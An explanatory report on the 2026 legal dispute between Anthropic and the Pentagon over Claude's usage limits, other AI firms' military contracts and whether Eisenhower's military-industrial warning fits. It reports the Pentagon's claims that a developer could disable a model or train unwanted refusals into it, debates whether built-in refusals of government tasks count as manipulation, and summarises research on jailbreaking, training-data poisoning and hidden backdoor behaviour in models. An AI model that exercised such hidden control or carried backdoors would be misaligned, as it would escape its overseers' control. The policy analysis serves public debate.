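The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. It stopped defending that claim in Lin's court after Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to installed models. The Pentagon's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could train unwanted behaviour into a future version. Lin was unconvinced because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

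The D.C. Circuit majority took the way Anthropic trains Claude as evidence supporting the Pentagon's case. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The judges were not reassured by the lack of a remote kill switch. They reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would shape each one.

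Testing can't fully answer that concern, because it can show that a model helps with the requests testers try, but not with every request it might receive in a war. Still, the same uncertainty applies to every supplier's model. The CDC's experience is also weak evidence about Claude Gov, since the agency was using a different version. And Anthropic's two disputed bans were contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing on Pentagon systems. The majority's argument was reasonable about a developer's general power over its model, but less convincing about what Anthropic was likely to do with Claude Gov.

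Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the word "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she concluded that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Because she found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the free speech claim.

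The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand. The government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic are no longer in effect, but the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not acted on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favourable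 to the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the dissent gives the other judges an argument they could adopt.

### What did the other companies accept?

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. His January memorandum required the "any lawful use" term in all AI contracts, so OpenAI, Google and xAI very probably accepted some version of it for classified work in 2026. The contract documents released so far don't show exactly what each company agreed to.

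On 27 February, the day of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI amended its contract to cover classified networks. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, and outsiders can't easily check his claim while the amendment's section on oversight remains secret.

OpenAI's published principles and Anthropic's bans both rule out mass domestic surveillance, but OpenAI's principles are less strict about autonomous weapons because they don't require a person to approve each strike. For example, a commander could send drones to attack any armoured vehicle in a certain valley for the next two hours. Her informed choice of targets, area and time might satisfy OpenAI. Anthropic's ban would probably rule out the mission if Claude selected and attacked the vehicles without further human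 involvement.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's principles bind the Pentagon. The principles describe which work the company will approve, whereas Anthropic insisted on putting its limits into the contract. Neither Google nor xAI is known to have made a comparable pledge. Some employees of OpenAI and Google would have preferred firmer limits, or at least a freer debate about them, and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

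A company could accept all lawful uses and still deliver a model that refuses some of them. Biddle reported in The Intercept that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse military requests. If the disputed contract documents behind his report were only drafts, they are still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they don't show what OpenAI accepted.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Pentagon more leverage in such negotiations. If training a model to refuse a task can count as manipulation, a company that rejects a refusal clause could be designated a supply chain risk as well as lose the contract. The technology trade association CCIA criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for making contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

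## Why did the companies take up military work, and does Eisenhower's warning fit?

The Trump administration can't have caused the earliest changes. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use a year before Donald Trump returned to office, and Anthropic made its first exceptions in June 2024. Meta announced its exemption on 4 November 2024, the day before the election. The new administration could at most have contributed to later changes, such as Google's in February 2025 and the Pentagon contracts that summer.

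Four main explanations remain: a belief that democracies must lead in AI, the prospect of revenue, government demand, and rivalry among the companies. They can all be true, but some fit the dates and figures better than others.

### The argument about democracies

Clegg (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the world would probably settle on one open-source AI standard, much as it had adopted Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. Infrastructure, manufacturing and finance would then rely on that standard, so it mattered whether it was American or Chinese. Clegg presented government use of Llama, including military use, as a way to establish an American standard.

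Hassabis and Manyika argued more broadly in Google's *Responsible AI* that "democracies should lead in AI development". When OpenAI joined Anduril's counter-drone project, its chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support for "U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

The executives may well have believed that democracies should lead in AI, but that doesn't explain why they took up military work when they did. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, yet Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. A company can also help a democracy lead in AI without selling to its armed forces. Hassabis and Manyika came closer to explaining the change when they described AI as a general-purpose technology that billions of people now use. In 2018, Google was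 deciding whether to take on particular military projects, whereas a company that sells the same chatbot to every other kind of office needs a reason to refuse the military.

Meta also had a commercial reason to make the argument. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, noted that the company was defending its practice of giving Llama away. The chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs had just called for export controls in response to the Reuters report on Chinese military use of the model. Congress would presumably find it harder to restrict Llama once American defence agencies relied on it. Meyer doubted that the report had prompted Meta's announcement, because the company could hardly have assembled so many partners in a couple of days.

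### Revenue, demand and rivalry

A company that received the full $200 million over its two-year Pentagon contract would have earned $100 million a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies about $380 million in 2024. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion, and Google's parent, Alphabet, reported about $350 billion.

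| Company and year | Revenue | $100 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | About $380 million | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $3.7 billion | 2.7% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | About $350 billion | 0.03% |

These percentages overstate the contracts' importance, because the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each company at signing. That was 0.04% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year. For Google, even the full contract ceiling would have been trivial. Meta gives Llama away, so it had no direct sales to gain.

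Still, Anthropic's executives changed the company's rules in June 2024, when it was small and they couldn't know how fast it would grow. In 2026, they estimated that the public sector, which includes civilian agencies, would bring in more than half a billion dollars of recurring revenue that year and several billion within five years, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. In GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* (2024), technology analyst Gadjo Sevilla suggested that a company that wins the military's trust may find it easier to win other customers. Future revenue is therefore a plausible motive for Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the 2025 contracts paid little.

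Government demand fits the dates better. The yearly value of AI-related federal contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by GZERO Media. OpenAI changed its policy five months later. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that by October 2024 the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each.

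On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to make it easier for inexperienced contractors to compete. It came too late to explain the policy changes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta announced its exemption eleven days later, but had probably been talking to its partners for longer. The memorandum is better evidence of how much the government already wanted the technology than of why the companies took up military work.

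The companies also sought government work themselves. Lazzaro reported that OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a firm that helps agencies buy software quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. OpenAI's GPT-4 was also part of an August 2024 partnership in which Microsoft and Palantir offered AI services for classified systems, three months before Anthropic announced its own arrangement with Palantir.

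Rivalry could explain why the later moves came so close together. Between 4 November 2024 and 4 February 2025, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced a military partnership or dropped a restriction. The four companies could also have been responding separately to the same demand. The evidence for rivalry is better in 2026, when OpenAI made its deal for classified work hours after the government punished Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). When a competitor is ready to step in, a company that refuses military work loses the business and may not prevent the use it objects to.

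Military demand and the hope of larger sales later best explain the timing. Rivalry between the companies better explains why the remaining limits on military use have been hard to keep. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is the best evidence that beliefs also mattered, because it put revenue at risk.

### Protests by staff

In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported that August. Google instead dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance nine months after the letter. Nusca (2025), in *Google's AI views evolve in an 'increasingly complex geopolitical landscape'*, connected that decision with Google's harder line towards protest. Earlier in 2024, Google had fired dozens of employees who protested against an Israeli military contract. Pichai wrote to staff that Google "is a business" and not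 a place to disrupt co-workers.

OpenAI employees raised ethical concerns internally after the Anduril deal, according to GZERO Media. Altman replied publicly that the company was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country. He gave a reasonable defence of shooting down hostile drones, but did not address what else the military might do with OpenAI's models.

Employees who protested in 2026 asked for less than Google's staff had in 2018, when they wanted the company to leave Project Maven altogether. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes an open letter from nearly 1,000 employees at Google and about 100 at OpenAI after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They asked their leaders only to keep essentially the same two limits that Anthropic had defended. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements in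 spring 2026 for work on classified networks. OpenAI said that the military would not use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### Are the models reliable enough?

The most developed technical objection predates most of the agreements. In October 2024, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argued that the military might have to keep its systems separate from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They were concerned about more than wrong answers:

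- An attacker can write inputs that get around a model's safeguards, or plant malicious text on websites that developers use for training. The attacker may also be able to hide behaviour in the model that appears only later.
- Military engineers normally trace every part of a system to its source. They can't do this for a model trained on huge amounts of web text and shaped by ratings from many unknown workers.
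- Training data often contains personal information, which a military could use to identify people for surveillance or attack. Adversaries can sometimes extract this data just by questioning the model.

A model built only for the military would solve some of these problems, but Khlaaf and colleagues expected it to remain inaccurate and vulnerable to data extraction. Their main examples of civilian harm came from Israeli targeting systems such as Lavender, which they acknowledged were not foundation models. Their 2024 case against using language models for targeting therefore relied mostly on known weaknesses of the technology, with little evidence from combat.

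Emelia Probasco, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defended the partnerships. She wrote about the Anduril project in the Washington Post in *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024). She told GZERO Media that the military needed Silicon Valley's expertise to stay at the cutting edge, and that some of the best uses might be dull ones, such as press releases and personnel forms. She also worried that the two sides might become too cosy and repeat the uncritical optimism of social media's early days.

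Her argument answers a blanket objection to military AI better than it answers an objection to using AI for targeting. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS, made a similar distinction. It called generative AI "immature and brittle", but accepted that this might not matter much for some military tasks. It urged particular care with weapons and with software that helps commanders choose targets.

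The US military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, according to *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* says that Palantir has reportedly integrated Claude into Maven Smart System.

Khlaaf restated her objection during the 2026 dispute, saying generative AI is often only 50% accurate. That figure means little without a specific task, and models have improved greatly since 2024, but her concerns about security and traceability don't depend on the figure. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, reports overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations, though it calls the evidence preliminary. Opinio Juris argues more persuasively that the companies largely set their own safety tests and that the military has adopted the models much faster than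 anyone has tested them for real-world risks. Both the Pentagon's confidence and Khlaaf's estimate are hard to check without independent results from realistic targeting tasks.

### What Eisenhower meant

President Dwight Eisenhower introduced the term "military-industrial complex" in a televised speech on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. According to the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said the United States had once had no arms industry, and makers of ploughshares could make swords when needed. He said the Cold War had led the country to create "a permanent armaments industry of vast proportions" alongside a military establishment of three and a half million people.

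Eisenhower considered this necessary, but he worried about the combined political power of the armed forces and their suppliers, and he urged Americans to guard against their "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". His warning applies even without a conspiracy, because an arms maker that sincerely believes in its product and can't survive without military orders will push for more of them.

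By that standard, the term describes Palantir and Anduril quite well, but frontier AI companies only in part. The biggest difference is financial. Palantir became profitable in 2022 thanks to a surge in military work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the half a billion dollars it had expected from the whole public sector for the year would be about 1.5% of its revenue. Google depends on the military even less. These companies look more like Eisenhower's makers of ploughshares, who can make swords but earn their money from other work.

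They are also a small part of the Pentagon's spending. The Bulletin found that the department earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI firms in the last fiscal year, out of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. The five largest arms makers receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money. Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley.

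### Staff, lobbying and influence

The movement of people fits Eisenhower's description better. In June 2025, the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as officers to help the Army adopt new technology: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI. Meta, Palantir and OpenAI were all offering AI to the military at the time, so the conflict of interest is obvious, though nobody has shown publicly that the officers influenced a contract.

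The Bulletin also lists senior officials with industry ties. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, and Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril. In the other direction, OpenAI hired former Biden administration officials for its national security team, according to OODA Loop's *Big Tech’s push into military AI is troubling*. However, most of the appointments in the Bulletin's account involve investors and specialised defence firms rather than companies that build frontier models.

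The Bulletin's nine firms increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, though the big arms makers still spend far more. Between 2022 and 2024, the nine firms and their employees also gave about 60% more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

Some of what the technology industry wanted has become policy. Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had promoted the flexible agreements that the CDAO used for its AI contracts, and in 2025 Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. But Pentagon leaders had their own reasons to want faster purchasing. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained in September 2001 that the department's rules drove businesses away.

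The companies may have had more influence on the debate about regulation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of using talk of an arms race as a pretext for abandoning established safety standards. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Bulletin, more mildly, that leading AI companies had framed too much regulation as a national security liability. His claim is easier to support because it concerns what the companies argued, not whether they were sincere.

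### Who can impose terms?

Eisenhower feared that suppliers would gain too much power over the government, but in 2026 the government used its power against one of its suppliers, Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic would have cut it off from a company that sells it vital chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline, Fortune (2026) reported.

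The government could do all of this even though Anthropic didn't depend on military money. The company's revenue rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.5 billion in the second, despite the Pentagon's designation in March. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but an order restricting who could use its models stopped the company from offering them at all.

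The companies have some bargaining power because the Pentagon can't easily build an equivalent model. A retired general complained in Fortune (2026) that the government "rents access to closed, proprietary systems it cannot fully control", and wanted Washington to invest in an alternative. But the Pentagon can switch between several suppliers, which limits what any one of them can demand.

Scholars who see a new military-industrial complex tend to focus on investors. Elke Schwarz, a military AI scholar at Queen Mary University of London, argues that Silicon Valley has reshaped the Pentagon's culture around speed and risk in ways that enrich venture capitalists. Roberto González, a professor at San José State University, compares the boom to the California Gold Rush, except that taxpayers supply the money. *Venture Capitalists Are Gunning for New Frontiers in Techno-War* (Hartung, 2024) made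 a similar case before most of the frontier companies' deals. These arguments are strongest for start-ups that need military contracts to repay their investors, and weaker for Google.

Others treat AI companies as opponents of the old military-industrial complex. *Guess who the US military just recruited* (Naughton, 2026) described AI as one of Hegseth's tools for breaking up the Pentagon's cosy relationships with a handful of bloated contractors. Sankar has long argued that mergers among arms makers weakened American defence and that technology firms can revive it, a view that also suits Palantir's business. Eisenhower was worried about political influence, and replacing one group of contractors with another would not remove it, though the new suppliers may well be cheaper or faster.

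A less famous warning in the address, that public policy could "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite", may apply more directly to frontier AI companies. Under the 2025 contracts, the four companies advise the Pentagon on its plans for AI and forecast the risks of their own future models. If officials lack the expertise to challenge that advice, the companies could shape military policy even while the Pentagon remains one of their smaller customers.
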